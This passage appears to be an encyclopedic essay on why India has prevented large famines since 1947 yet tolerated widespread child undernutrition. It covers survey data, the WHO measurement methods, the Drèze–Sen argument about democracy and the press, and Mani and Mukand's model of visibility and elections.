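# India's record of preventing famine while tolerating chronic undernutrition

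## India's two records: no large famine, widespread undernutrition

India became independent in August 1947, four years after a famine in Bengal that killed between 1.5 and 3 million people. It has had no famine of that size since, but over the same decades it has had one of the world's largest populations of undernourished children. In the national survey of 2023-24, 29 per cent of Indian children under five were too short for their age and 32 per cent weighed too little for it.

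The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen made this contrast famous. They argued that elections and a free press pushed Indian governments to prevent famines but did much less to make them reduce everyday undernutrition. Other economists, political scientists and nutrition researchers have offered rival explanations, and some doubt one of the two records. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a famine and how to measure hunger that does its damage over years.

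### Famine, entitlement and chronic undernutrition

Famine means a sudden collapse in many people's ability to get food, with a sharp rise in deaths. A drought that ruins the harvest is not a famine if relief prevents that rise, and neither is chronic undernutrition, even if people die somewhat younger because of it. Demographers measure a famine by estimating excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected at a stated normal death rate. The estimate depends on the normal rate they choose and the period over which they count deaths.

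Sen defines a person's entitlement as the food they can obtain by legal means, such as growing it, buying it with wages or receiving public support. Suppose a farm labourer earns 300 rupees a day and rice costs 30 rupees a kilogram, so a day's wage buys ten kilograms. If the price doubles, it buys five. If drought also halves the number of days he can find work, his average falls to two and a half kilograms a day. He has lost three quarters of his entitlement, even though the shops may hold as much rice as before. A famine can therefore start with rising prices or lost work, not only a poor harvest, and a government can fight it by paying wages as well as by shipping grain.

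Chronic undernutrition, often called endemic undernutrition, is a long-lasting shortfall in growth and health caused by poor diet, repeated illness or both. Illness contributes because a child with diarrhoea eats less and absorbs less of the food. A family can therefore have enough grain and still have an undernourished child.

Both causes are common in India. The International Institute for Population Sciences (IIPS) in Mumbai runs the country's main household survey of health and nutrition for the health ministry. Its *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026) reports that 7.9 per cent of children under five had had diarrhoea in the previous two weeks, and that only 15.3 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months were getting an adequate diet. For a breastfed child, "adequate" means food from at least four food groups and a minimum number of meals a day, so a child who fills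 up on rice or bread alone does not meet the standard.

### The famine record

The official commission of inquiry into the Bengal famine estimated that about 1.5 million people died. Sen later estimated about 3 million. Any estimate of excess mortality has to choose what period to count and how to allow for unrecorded deaths, and these choices explain much of the gap. Sen counted over a longer period than the commission did, which matters because epidemics, above all malaria, kept killing weakened people well after the worst of the food crisis had passed. He also allowed for deaths that village registrars had missed. Either figure is large enough to serve as a benchmark for what came later.

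Since independence, crop failure has threatened to cause famine at least four times: during the Bihar drought of 1966-67, after a run of failed harvests in Maharashtra in 1970-73, in West Bengal in 1979, and in Gujarat and other parts of the west and north-west in 1987. Each time, governments brought in grain, hired people on public works, or did both, and no recorded death toll came close to that of the 1943 Bengal famine. Researchers dispute how many people died in some of these droughts and whether "no famine" is the right description of all of them.

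Calling a famine "averted" implies that mass death would have followed without relief. The lost crops and the relief are on record, but this claim is an inference from the effects of comparable losses in earlier times and other places. The inference is strongest where incomes collapsed across a wide area and relief visibly replaced them.

### How to tell whether a child is undernourished

Child undernutrition is measured mainly by three comparisons with a reference. A stunted child is far below the reference for height at its age, a wasted child for weight at its height, and an underweight child for weight at its age. World Health Organization (WHO) researchers developed the reference by measuring healthy children living in good conditions in six countries, including India. Some economists argue that the reference suits Indian children badly.

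"Far below" has an exact meaning. The WHO tables give, for each age and sex, the median and the standard deviation, which measures how widely healthy children spread around that median. A child's z-score is the number of standard deviations between the child and the median:

z = (child's measurement − median) / standard deviation

A child with a z-score below −2 counts as stunted (height for age), wasted (weight for height) or underweight (weight for age), and a score below −3 counts as severe. For a boy of exactly four, WHO's *Height-for-age BOYS* gives a median of 103.3 cm and a standard deviation of 4.19 cm, so he counts as stunted if he is shorter than 94.9 cm (103.3 − 2 × 4.19).

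Weights need a slightly longer formula, because healthy children's weights spread further above the median than below it. WHO's statisticians use

z = [(X / M)^L − 1] / (L × S)

where X is the child's weight, M the median, S the relative spread and L a correction for the lopsided shape.

A hypothetical three-month-old boy is 57.0 cm long and weighs 4.8 kg. WHO's *Length-for-age BOYS* gives a median of 61.4 cm at that age and a third percentile of 57.6 cm. The third percentile lies 1.88 standard deviations below the median, so one standard deviation is about 2.0 cm and his length-for-age z-score is about −2.2. WHO's *Weight-for-age BOYS* puts the cutoff, two standard deviations below the median, at 5.0 kg. WHO's *Weight-for-length BOYS* lists L = −0.3521, M = 5.1259 and S = 0.08481 for his length, and the LMS formula gives a z-score of −0.78.

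| Comparison | The boy | Reference median | Line at −2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length for age | 57.0 cm | 61.4 cm | just over 57.3 cm | stunted |
| Weight for age | 4.8 kg | 6.4 kg | 5.0 kg | underweight |
| Weight for length | 4.8 kg | 5.1 kg | 4.3 kg | not wasted |

He is small all over and might be mistaken for a healthy younger baby. If diarrhoea then brings him down to 4.2 kg, his weight-for-length z-score drops to −2.4 and he is wasted as well. A few weeks of good feeding could restore the weight, but lost length is much harder to recover. Wasting can therefore appear and disappear within a season, while stunting builds up over months and years. Underweight mixes the two, since a child can weigh little for its age because it is short, thin or both.

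In a population that grew exactly like the WHO reference, about 2.3 per cent of children would fall below the −2 cut-off on each comparison, only because healthy children vary in height and weight. India's rate of stunting is about thirteen times that, and its rate of wasting is about eight times.

### Four rounds of the National Family Health Survey

The National Family Health Survey (NFHS) began in 1992-93. The International Institute for Population Sciences (IIPS) sends teams to a random sample of homes to interview adults and weigh and measure young children. For the sixth round, NFHS-6, they visited 679,238 households between May 2023 and December 2024, in every state except Manipur. IIPS still labels the results provisional. The government released the national and state fact sheets on 29 May 2026, and provisional district sheets followed in August, as Hindustan Times' *Some of India's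 health, social gains have percolated down to district-level* (2026) reported. Opposition politicians objected to omissions from the national sheets, including anaemia.

A consistent series for children under five starts with the third round. The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Child Malnutrition* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament, notes that the first round covered children under four and the second covered children under three. The figures for the fourth and fifth rounds come from the fact sheets in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-5) 2019-21*.

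| Round | Stunted (%) | Underweight (%) | Wasted (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFHS-3, 2005-06 | 48.0 | 42.5 | 19.8 | Ministry of Women and Child Development |
| NFHS-4, 2015-16 | 38.4 | 35.8 | 21.0 | Ministry of Health and Family Welfare |
| NFHS-5, 2019-21 | 35.5 | 32.1 | 19.3 | Ministry of Health and Family Welfare |
| NFHS-6, 2023-24 | 29.3 | 31.8 | 19.0 | IIPS |

Over eighteen years, stunting fell by almost two fifths and underweight by a quarter, but wasting barely changed. About one young child in five was wasted in every survey round, in years of good and bad harvests, although textbooks usually treat wasting as a sign of sudden shortage. The joint WHO and UNICEF scale for grading countries classes wasting as "very high" at 15 per cent or more and stunting at 30 per cent or more. India has only now fallen below the stunting threshold.

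Children under five make up 8.0 per cent of India's population in NFHS-6, or about 116 million of some 1.45 billion people. On that basis, roughly 34 million are stunted, 37 million underweight and 22 million wasted, and many children are in more than one group.

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *National Family Health Survey 2015-16 (NFHS-4)* (2017) carried a warning that its figures might not be strictly comparable with those of earlier rounds because the samples differed in size. Sample size alone could not produce a fall of almost ten points in stunting. The sampling errors IIPS publishes for the latest round work out at about 0.3 of a percentage point either way for both stunting and underweight. The drop in stunting from 35.5 to 29.3 per cent is far outside that margin, but the changes in underweight, from 32.1 to 31.8 per cent, and in wasting, from 19.3 to 19.0 per cent,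 are too small to distinguish from no change. Underweight stayed at 33.8 per cent in the countryside, so any improvement came from the towns, where it fell from 27.3 to 25.3 per cent.

This combination is odd. If many fewer children are short for their age, and no more are thin for their height, then fewer should weigh too little for their age. One explanation, that children really did grow taller without gaining weight to match, fits only some of the data. It would make children thinner for their height, which is consistent with the fall in the share who were overweight, from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent. But it should also have increased severe wasting, which fell from 7.7 to 5.2 per cent.

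Better measurement may account for part of the pattern. A struggling toddler's length is harder to measure accurately than their weight. Errors in length, in either direction, make some children appear stunted or overweight when they are neither. Fewer errors would lower the recorded rates of stunting, severe wasting and overweight together while barely changing weight for age, which is close to what happened. The fact sheets do not contain enough information to determine how much of the fall in stunting comes from better measurement. It probably makes sense to rely mainly on the weight figures for the last few years and on the whole series for the last twenty.

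The figures for adults give some support to the gloomier reading. Between the last two rounds, the share of women whose weight is too low for their height rose from 18.7 to 19.7 per cent, and the share of men rose from 16.2 to 19.7 per cent. The share of women who are overweight or obese also rose, from 24.0 to 30.7 per cent, so the country as a whole is not short of calories.

A second official source, the government's Poshan Tracker database, has very different figures. Workers at India's anganwadis, the village and neighbourhood centres that provide meals and early childcare, weigh and measure enrolled children and enter the results. In June 2025 the database covered about 70 million children, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development reported that 37.1 per cent of them were stunted, 15.9 per cent underweight and 5.5 per cent wasted. The stunting rate is higher than the survey's,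 but the underweight rate is half the survey's and the wasting rate is less than a third of it.

The registered children are not a random sample, and the people who weigh them also run the service whose performance the figures reflect. The NFHS has neither weakness, which is why researchers on all sides of the argument prefer it. Even official documents that quote the survey sometimes differ slightly. For instance, a summary from the Consulate General of India, São Paulo, *NFHS-6 (2023–24)* (2026), gives the underweight rate in the fourth round as 35.7 per cent, while the fact sheet gives 35.8.

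### What undernutrition does to a child

Few undernourished children starve to death, and far more die of diarrhoea, pneumonia or measles that a better-fed child would have survived. To estimate the deaths due to undernutrition, researchers therefore have to work out how much more likely a small or thin child is to die of each disease, and then how many deaths would be prevented if every child grew normally.

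*Global Burden of Disease*, a large international project that compares causes of death, does this for every country. Its latest analysis, *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, counts children with z-scores below −1, including some whom the NFHS would class as normal. Even in a healthy population, about 16 per cent of children fall below that line. The project's death estimates therefore cover a much wider group than the stunted and wasted children in the Indian tables. Terms also vary between studies. *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Child Growth Failure, 1990–2021* (Lin, Buys and colleagues, 2025) treats both wasting and stunting as signs of chronic malnutrition, though many clinicians would call wasting acute.

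Indian children have nonetheless become much less likely to die before the age of five. The Consulate General of India, São Paulo, citing official registration data, gives 45 such deaths per 1,000 births in 2014 and 28 in 2024. United Nations estimates in the same summary put the fall since 1990 at 79 per cent, compared with 61 per cent worldwide. Survival has improved much faster than weight because vaccines, hospital births and better care can keep a small child alive without making the child grow.

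With about 23 million births a year, a death rate of 28 per 1,000 still means that some 650,000 young children die annually from all causes. If undernutrition were decisive in just under a quarter of these deaths, it would kill as many children in ten years as the Bengal famine killed people of all ages, by the official count.

For children who survive undernutrition, its timing matters a great deal. The brain develops fastest in the first 1,000 days, from conception to the second birthday, and according to Down To Earth's *Don't waste the future* (2026), poor nutrition in that period can do lasting harm to body and mind. Yet NFHS-6 figures show that more than four fifths of Indian children between six months and two years old do not get an adequate diet. Data For India's *Child stunting in India* links early stunting to weaker learning and lower earnings later, and adds that children seldom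 catch up in height after those years unless their surroundings improve dramatically.

The size of undernutrition's effect on learning and earnings is harder to estimate than its effect on survival. Stunted children tend to come from poorer homes, with less-educated parents and worse schools nearby, all of which would hold a child back regardless of height. Comparing tall and short adults therefore overstates the benefit of better food alone. There is much less doubt that undernutrition reduces both learning and earnings, and a child undernourished at age one will be looking for work some fifteen or twenty years later, after several elections.

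## Drèze and Sen: starvation makes news and chronic undernutrition does not

The slowness of this damage is central to the best-known explanation of India's two records. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Drèze and Sen (1989) argued that voters notice starvation and will punish ministers who allow it, while chronic undernutrition seldom becomes news or an issue that parties fight over. Sen had developed the theory of entitlement in the 1970s, and Drèze had studied drought relief in Indian villages.

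### Why better harvests are not enough of an answer

Drèze and Sen doubt the common view that the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s, ended famine in India. Famines became rarer in the first half of the twentieth century, while food output per head was falling. Output per head rose somewhat after independence, but much of the extra grain replaced imports or went into government stores, and the amount people ate hardly changed in forty years.

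In *Africa and India*, Sen (1987) compared the food supplies of poor countries. In 1983 India had 2,115 calories per person per day, slightly less than Sudan (2,122) and Ethiopia (2,162), which both had famines that decade. These figures are rough, but a difference in average supply clearly cannot explain why India avoided famine. Rural India had not become rich enough to withstand a bad year either, since poverty there had fallen very slowly.

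The remaining explanation is relief. Drèze and Sen credit an administrative system that replaces the incomes people lose in a drought or flood, and a political system that makes officials use it. They call the political part a "triggering mechanism".

### From lost wages to relief work

A famine threat usually starts with a loss of work. When the rains fail, farmers have nothing to plant or weed, and labourers lose their wages months before the harvest would have come in. Sen (1991) recounts in *Public Action to Remedy Hunger* that landless labourers in Bangladesh began to starve in 1974 when summer floods stopped the transplanting of rice, long before the damaged crop was due.

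Reporters and opposition politicians find labourers who have lost their wages and publicise their distress. Ministers fear losing their seats, so they order officials to open relief works. The labourers earn a wage again, and traders bring in grain because customers can pay for it again.

Markets can fail to get food to people in two ways. Sen's *Hunger and Entitlements* calls it "pull failure" when people no longer have the income to buy food, and "response failure" when they have the money but traders do not supply the grain, perhaps because a few of them have cornered the market. Indian relief treats lost income as the main problem, so it often pays wages in cash. Cash also makes merchants less likely to ship food from a hungry district to a richer one, as they did in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973. The government's own grain stocks help protect against hoarding by traders.

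Preventing a famine need not cost much. Sen supposes that a tenth of a country's people are at risk of starving, which is more than most famines affect. Because they are poor, they would normally earn only about 3 per cent of national income and eat 4 or 5 per cent of the food. Replacing all their income and food would take no more than those shares, and less would be needed because most of them still have something. The calculation is only an illustration, but it explains why Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent once a government with a working administration seriously tries.

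### The Famine Codes

India inherited much of that administration from British rule. In 1880 a Famine Commission recommended written instructions for each region. The Famine Codes that followed set out how local officials should recognise an approaching famine and what relief they should give. People fit to work could take jobs on public works, such as building roads or digging wells, at a subsistence wage. Those who could not work received "gratuitous relief", or support without labour in return.

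The commissioners made work the condition of relief because officials could not investigate millions of applicants one by one. If a labourer can normally earn 300 rupees a day in the fields and a relief site pays 150, he will go to the site only when no farmer will hire him. The low wage therefore selects people in need without any inquiry into their means. The work requirement also makes hungry people do hard labour, and Sen concedes that there is "something rather contrary" in that.

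The Codes aimed to do little more than keep people alive. Drèze and Sen quote a government circular of 1883, according to which the state had a duty to save life but was "not bound to maintain the labouring community at its normal level of comfort". Independent India has paid more generously, but Drèze and Sen question how far its governments have abandoned that view. A labourer's family that was undernourished before a drought will probably still be undernourished after it, even if relief goes exactly as planned.

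British officials applied the Codes unevenly. Relief succeeded easily where they used the Codes actively, according to Sen, but they often began too late. Death rates rose sharply in two famines at the end of the nineteenth century, and several historians blame this partly on meagre relief. The successes somewhat weaken an explanation based on elections, because colonial officials had no voters to fear. Relief was possible without elections, which may instead make it dependable.

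The largest change after 1947 was in grain policy. British administrators had refused on principle to interfere in the grain trade, but independent India built public stocks and a public distribution system, the network of shops that sell or give out subsidised grain. Officials could now release grain when prices began to climb, so that relief wages kept their value.

### Bengal in 1943: a famine that officials did not declare

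The Bengal famine took place sixty years after the first Codes, and the government of Bengal did not use them. In Sen's account, the trouble began with a wartime boom. The Japanese army was close to the border, military spending rose sharply in Calcutta, and people in the city had more money to spend. Rural labourers had to compete with them for rice. Panic and speculation then drove the price far beyond what a field worker could pay.

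The governor, Sir Thomas Rutherford, told the viceroy in a letter that he had not declared a famine because he would then have had to provide the relief that the Famine Code prescribed. Sen (1987), in *Food and Freedom*, treats the letter as evidence that officials under the old system had detailed instructions for recognising and declaring a famine, but no legal duty to declare one and little political risk in keeping quiet. Bengal had an elected provincial assembly, but most adults could not vote, and the governor and viceroy answered to London.

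The press was slow as well. The colonial government had wide powers over newspapers and used the war to justify them. *The Statesman*, a British-owned Calcutta daily edited by Ian Stephens, began its crusading editorials only in mid-October 1943, when the famine had lasted about five months. Sen gives the paper much of the credit for the relief that followed, though that relief was late and feeble.

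Rutherford's letter is strong evidence that the government knew enough about the famine to work out what declaring it would require. It is less certain that voters and a free press would have changed the decision, because so much else was different in 1943, above all the war. But an elected chief minister who wrote such a letter today would have good reason to worry that it would leak.

### The drought of 1987

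The post-independence system had already faced a severe test in Maharashtra in 1970-73, when cereal output fell to 51 kg per person in the worst year, less than a third of what the average Indian ate. Nearly five million people worked on the state's relief projects, and Drèze and Sen found very few of the usual signs of famine.

The drought of 1987 covered more of the country. India's grain output per head in 1987-88 was about 13 per cent below its average for 1984-86, but cereal prices rose by only about 7 per cent. The Famine Commission of 1880 had expected grain to reach three times its ordinary price in a severe scarcity. A labourer whose daily wage normally buys ten kilograms of rice can still buy about nine and a third after a 7 per cent rise, but only three and a third if the price triples.

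Public grain stocks accounted for most of the effect on prices. The government held 23.6 million tonnes in January 1987 and reduced its stocks to 10 million during the drought. Those stocks had come from larger harvests, so the green revolution deserves some credit for preventing famine, even though it barely raised average consumption.

Stable prices help only people who have money. The subsidy on ration-shop grain was very small per person in the countryside, even in drought years, and the shops routinely received less grain than planned. Poor families got most of their support from public works.

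Gratuitous relief, which was for people who could not work, also reached many of those it was meant for. Drèze looked at everyone who received it in three villages in Gujarat during the drought, most of them elderly, widowed or disabled. Only one of the twenty-six cases showed any sign of fraud. Drèze and Sen note that cheating was widespread in the same area in anti-poverty schemes that chose people by income, which is much easier to hide than old age or disability. But only about half the villages in the area had any gratuitous relief.

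The 1987 drought is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of why the government used it. Public works were an established routine by then, and officials might have opened them without any pressure from journalists or the opposition. The politics are clearer in a later drought. In June 2003, with a state election approaching, Rajasthan's government employed close to four million labourers on relief works and related programmes. Drèze (2004) concludes in *Democracy and Right to Food* that ministers "did not take any chances". He had watched the campaign for relief closely, and the timing fits his conclusion, although a government with no election ahead might have hired many of the same people.

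### Information and pressure

Newspapers do two different jobs in this account: they inform the government, and they put it under pressure.

A famine does not begin everywhere at once, so a report of hunger in one remote district can warn officials of what is about to happen elsewhere. In the 1980s, aid agencies put much effort into formal early-warning systems, which try to predict famine from crop, price and weather data. Drèze and Sen thought these systems were less important than they seemed. India, Botswana, Cape Verde and Zimbabwe had all prevented famines without relying much on them. Such models follow only a few variables and can miss a famine that starts from something else. A government that silences its press may also deceive itself, as China's leaders did in 1958-61, when they believed the country had far more grain than it did.

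Pressure on governments matters because they often know about hunger and do nothing. Drèze and Sen blame most neglect of famine threats on "negligence or smugness or callousness" rather than ignorance. Without elections or critical newspapers, rulers suffer very little from a famine that kills their people. Sen argues that democracy spreads the penalty to those in power. The opposition can use a report of starvation to attack the government in the assembly, and the minister responsible has to reply.

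India no longer lacks much information about chronic undernutrition. Any minister can look up the share of stunted children in their state in the National Family Health Survey. If Drèze and Sen are right, publishing better figures will achieve little until somebody can use them to embarrass a government.

### Why chronic undernutrition stays out of the news

In a single paragraph of their 1989 book, Drèze and Sen describe the illness and early deaths that chronic hunger causes as "primarily a statistical picture rather than being immediately palpable". Newspapers report starvation deaths, but it is much harder to get them to report on people who have eaten badly for years, or to persuade political parties to fight about it. Drèze and Sen judged that doing so had been "largely beyond the normal activities of journalists and politicians in India".

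Chronic undernutrition causes few visible deaths in any one place. An Indian village of 1,000 people has about 16 births a year. At the national rate of 28 deaths per 1,000 births, it loses a child under five about once every two years. If undernutrition is decisive in a quarter of those deaths, it kills one child in the village about every nine years, and the parents and the doctor will see only a death from pneumonia or diarrhoea. Bengal had about 60 million people in 1943, so the famine killed between 25 and 50 people in an average village of 1,000, most of them within a year or two, and a reporter could not have missed those deaths.

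Chronic undernutrition also has no clear starting date. Journalists can compare conditions before and after a drought, and the opposition can count the government's delay from the date the drought began. A child who is short for their age doesn't stand out, because the neighbours' children are probably short too.

Drèze and Sen thought visibility was only part of the explanation, and that chronic undernutrition was also the harder problem. Famine relief protects an income that people had until recently. Ending chronic undernutrition means raising families' incomes above anything they have known and providing health care, clean water and schooling. They added that mass illiteracy had helped keep long-term deprivation out of politics, because people who cannot read find it difficult to press their demands. Kerala, where most people could read, had built much better public services than the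 rest of India.

### The argument in eight premises

The argument has the following premises. Their wording is a reconstruction, and the brackets show what kind of claim each one makes.

1. Famines begin when particular groups lose their entitlement to food, often through lost wages or higher prices. (Empirical)
2. A government with a working administration can restore those entitlements quickly and at modest cost. (Empirical)
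3. Journalists and opposition politicians can easily find starvation and make the public care about it. (Empirical)
4. Where there are elections and a free press, a government that ignores starvation runs a serious risk of losing office. (Empirical)
5. Governments try hard to avoid losing office. (An assumption about motives)
6. Most of the harm from chronic undernutrition shows up only in statistics. (Empirical)
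7. Harm of that kind seldom becomes news or an election issue unless people work to make it one. (Empirical)
8. Governments under no such pressure do much less about undernutrition than they could. (Empirical, but it depends on a judgement of what they could have done)

Premises 1 to 5 together imply that a democratic government will prevent famines, while premises 5 to 8 imply that the same government may do little about chronic undernutrition.

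The evidence for these premises is uneven. The droughts since independence support the claim that relief works, and the village arithmetic strongly supports the claim that most of the harm from chronic undernutrition is invisible locally. Premise 4 is less secure, because voters may stay loyal to a caste or party whatever happens, or may blame the weather. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, also objects that Sen's case depends partly on assumptions about human motivation that he makes in advance of the evidence. That is a fair description of premise 5, though few people familiar with electoral politics would reject the premise.

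The second half of the argument depends most on premise 8, which is also the hardest to test. If undernutrition is very difficult to reduce, even a government under intense pressure might have done little better.

### A count of opinion articles

One attempt to measure press attention bears directly on premise 7. Drèze reports a count of the opinion articles on the editorial page of *The Hindu*, a leading English-language daily, between January and June 2000. Of 300 articles, about 30 dealt with social questions of any kind, including education, poverty, gender and human rights, and none was about health or nutrition. According to figures in Drèze's article, 47 per cent of young Indian children were underweight at the time.

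The result is striking, but the sample is narrow. *The Hindu* has an educated readership, and most Indian voters read newspapers in other languages or none at all. Opinion pages can also differ from news pages. Most importantly, the count lacks a comparison. Gujarat and Rajasthan had a serious drought in the first half of 2000, and counting opinion articles about it would have shown whether columnists ignored only chronic hunger or the rural poor in general. Either would be a failure of the press, but only neglect specific to chronic hunger would support Drèze and Sen's contrast.

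The count also leaves out parliament, where members can put written and oral questions to ministers. Counting the questions about children's health or food would show whether politicians raised these subjects as rarely as columnists did. Without those figures, the claim that chronic undernutrition is missing from political debate depends mainly on the judgement of people who follow Indian politics closely.

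### How the argument changed after 1982

Sen made both parts of this argument in "How Is India Doing?", a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He noted that newspapers reported acute starvation prominently, while at least a third of rural people went hungry quietly. "Persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system," he wrote. At that stage he attributed the difference largely to what India's elite would and would not tolerate, and gave little weight to the fear of losing elections. He returned to the subject in papers in 1983 and 1984.

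The journalist N. Ram, later editor-in-chief of *The Hindu*, wrote "An Independent Press and Anti-Hunger Strategies" for a 1986 conference in Helsinki. Sen credited Ram with studying how the Indian press responds to hunger in much greater depth than Sen had. Drèze and Sen then cited Ram, along with Sen's own earlier papers, for the claim that chronic deprivation is hard to turn into news. As a working journalist, Ram was in a good position to judge that difficulty, although he was also describing his own profession.

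By the end of 1986, elections had become central to the argument. In a lecture in Delhi that December, published as *Africa and India*, Sen argued that governments act against famine to avoid embarrassment and perhaps defeat at the polls. He added that starvation gets media attention immediately, while endemic hunger "hardly ever" does.

The claim about famine then became bolder. The 1989 book said that Indian governments would find it extremely hard to get away with neglecting a famine. A year later, in the lecture published as *Public Action to Remedy Hunger*, Sen extended the claim to the whole world, saying there was hardly any case of famine in an independent democracy with an uncensored press. By 1999, in a passage that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, he wrote that a democratic government facing elections and criticism "cannot help but make such an effort". The stronger version is easier to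 remember but easier to refute, because one well-documented famine in a democracy would disprove it.

In 2004 Drèze still described chronic undernutrition as a "silent emergency", but he attributed it much more to the exclusion of poor people from politics than to the difficulty of making hunger visible. In a later interview, Reset DOC's *The Uncertain Glory Still Under Observation*, he named India's extreme inequalities of class, caste and gender as the likely reason for its slow progress in health and education.

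In *An Uncertain Glory* (2013), Drèze and Sen returned to India's deprivations after two decades of rapid economic growth. They criticised India's governments for failing to use the money from that growth to improve people's lives, but did not conclude that democracy was the problem. Inside Story's review of the book sums up their advice as making more effective use of the opportunities democracy provides.

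### Could editors choose differently?

Journalists decide what counts as news. An editor could send a reporter to the same village every month and print the weights of its children, and the story would be as true as any report of a drought. Newspapers have commercial reasons not to do this, because they depend on advertising and advertisers want readers with money to spend. If that is why chronic hunger goes unreported, the 1989 book understates the responsibility of owners and editors when it calls chronic hunger "inherently" difficult to report.

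Drèze and Sen accept much of this. In 1989 they wrote that the situation could change, that there were already some signs of change, and that the public could play "a very creative role". Sen thought political incentives would grow enormously if journalists and parties took up chronic hunger, and Drèze wrote that its neglect was "not immutable". They base their reply on what Sen calls public reasoning, the open discussion through which people change their minds about what a government owes them. Campaigners, researchers and voters can take part in it, and editors may take up the subject once their readers begin to care.

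Schooling is Drèze's best example of such a change. India's National Education Policy of 1986 did not mention a right to education, and officials assumed that many children would remain out of school for years. By the early 2000s, most people took it for granted that every village should have a school, and parliament had added the right to elementary education to the constitution. School attendance rose quickly in the 1990s, even though governments were trying to cut spending. Health care did not gain the same acceptance, and public spending on it fell as a share of national income. Lack of schooling is no more dramatic than undernutrition, so news value alone cannot explain why the two have been treated differently.

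The example makes their reply more convincing but weakens the original explanation. If people can turn a slow, undramatic harm into a political issue, its lack of drama cannot fully explain why nobody has done so. The lack of drama makes the work harder, but one still has to ask who in India had the means and the motive to do it. A nutrition campaign also faces an obstacle that a campaign for schools does not, because many parents who can see whether their village has a school cannot tell that their own child is too short.

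## Economists of elections: voters reward what they can see a government do

If a newspaper printed the weights of a village's children every month, readers would learn that many were undernourished, but not whether the chief minister was to blame. The cause might be dirty water, a measles outbreak, low wages or the mothers' poor health. Some economists think this difficulty in assigning blame could explain why India prevents famine but tolerates chronic undernutrition, even if newspapers covered both fully. In their view, voters judge a government by the results that reveal most about its competence, so politicians spend money on achieving those results.

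Mani and Mukand (2007) model this idea mathematically in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, with famine and malnutrition as the leading example. They define visibility as how easily voters can judge a government's competence from an outcome.

### The model

The model has an incumbent government, voters who all want the same things, and a challenger of unknown ability. The government provides two public goods, which here are famine prevention (A) and child nutrition (B). The result for each good is

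z = τ + e + ε

where τ is the government's competence, e is the money and effort it spends on that good, and ε is luck, meaning everything else that affects the result. Luck averages zero, and its variance σ² measures how noisy the result is. The two goods differ only in that σ² is larger for nutrition.

Voters see the results but not the spending. Mani and Mukand defend this by pointing to voter illiteracy, corruption and unreliable budget figures in poor countries. Nobody knows the government's competence at the start, including the government itself. Everyone begins with the same estimate, τ̄, and the same uncertainty about it. Events then run in this order:

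1. The government learns the probability of an election, D, and chooses how much effort to put into each good.
2. Voters see both results and revise their estimate of the government's competence.
3. If there is an election, voters compare that estimate with the competence of an average challenger, and also take the two candidates' charisma into account. If there is no election, the government stays.
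4. Whoever is in office serves a second and final term.

A selfish government makes no effort in the final term, because it has no further election to win. Results then depend on competence alone, so a forward-looking voter in step 3 cares only about competence and charisma. Their revised estimate of competence is a weighted average:

estimate = [h_τ τ̄ + h_A(z_A − e_A*) + h_B(z_B − e_B*)] / (h_τ + h_A + h_B)

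Each h is a precision (1 divided by the variance), so a noisy result gets little weight. The e* terms are the efforts that voters expect. Voters know that any government will try hard before an election, and they subtract that effort before judging the result. The effort therefore doesn't mislead voters, but the government can't stop trying, because voters would blame the worse result on incompetence.

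Let R be the value of staying in office, and let the challenger's advantage in charisma be equally likely to take any value between −c₀ and c₀. One more unit of effort on good j is then worth

(R × D / 2c₀) × h_j / (h_τ + h_A + h_B)

to the government, which adds effort until the next unit would cost more than that. Dividing the condition for one good by the condition for the other gives

marginal cost of A / marginal cost of B = h_A / h_B

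A planner who cared only about voters' welfare would instead set the ratio of marginal costs equal to the relative value that voters place on the two goods. The government's version of this condition does not include that value. The government would therefore favour famine prevention, because its result is the clearer signal, even if voters would gain far more from better nutrition.

### A worked example

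Suppose the variance is 2.5 for competence, 2 for luck in famine prevention and 10 for luck in nutrition. The precisions are then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 1, so they are also the weights in the voters' estimate. If both results are two points better than expected, the famine result raises the government's reputation by 1 point and the nutrition result by 0.2.

If c₀ is 10, each point of reputation adds 5 percentage points to the chance of re-election. If office is worth 2,000 units, a point of reputation is then worth 100 units when an election is certain. Suppose also that the cost of each extra unit of effort on either good rises steadily, so that the tenth costs 10 and the fiftieth costs 50. The government then spends 100 × 0.5 = 50 units on famine prevention and 100 × 0.1 = 10 on nutrition.

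| Case | Famine prevention | Child nutrition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results equally clear (variance 2), election certain | 35.7 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Nutrition noisier (variance 10), election certain | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Nutrition noisier, 40 per cent chance of an election | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Nutrition noisier, no election | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Famine prevention gains 14 units between the first two rows, although nothing about famine has changed. Voters learn less from nutrition, so they rely more on the famine result, and the government responds by doing more to prevent famine.

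The lower rows show that when an election becomes certain instead of unlikely, effort on nutrition rises from 4 to 10 and effort on famine prevention rises from 20 to 50. Both increase, but the gap between the two widens. Mani and Mukand prove that the gap widens under more general conditions, as long as the two goods compete for the same resources and costs do not rise too steeply. In this example, elections would help Indian children, but less than they would help people at risk of famine.

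The bottom row is too harsh, because British officials in India faced no voters and still ran some effective relief. Mani and Mukand say that a government that itself had some concern for results would behave in broadly the same way.

Mani and Mukand also have a second version of the model, in which competence makes effort on nutrition more productive. In this version, voters' expectations can become self-fulfilling. If voters expect the government to do nothing about nutrition, they attribute any improvement to luck, so the government gets no credit and has no reason to try. If they expect a serious effort, they take the same improvement as evidence of competence. Mani and Mukand use this to explain why Kerala and Sri Lanka have better health and schooling than places with similar levels of democracy. The second version also implies that the gap between the two goods narrows once a country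 is democratic enough. It is more realistic than the first but harder to refute, because it is consistent with both neglect and success.

The 2007 paper does not test the model. Its main outside support is a cross-country study by Gauri and Khaleghian, which found lower immunisation coverage in democracies than in autocracies. This fits the model, since parents notice a hospital more readily than a disease their child never caught, but other differences between the countries could also explain it.

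### Reporting a harm and attributing it to a government

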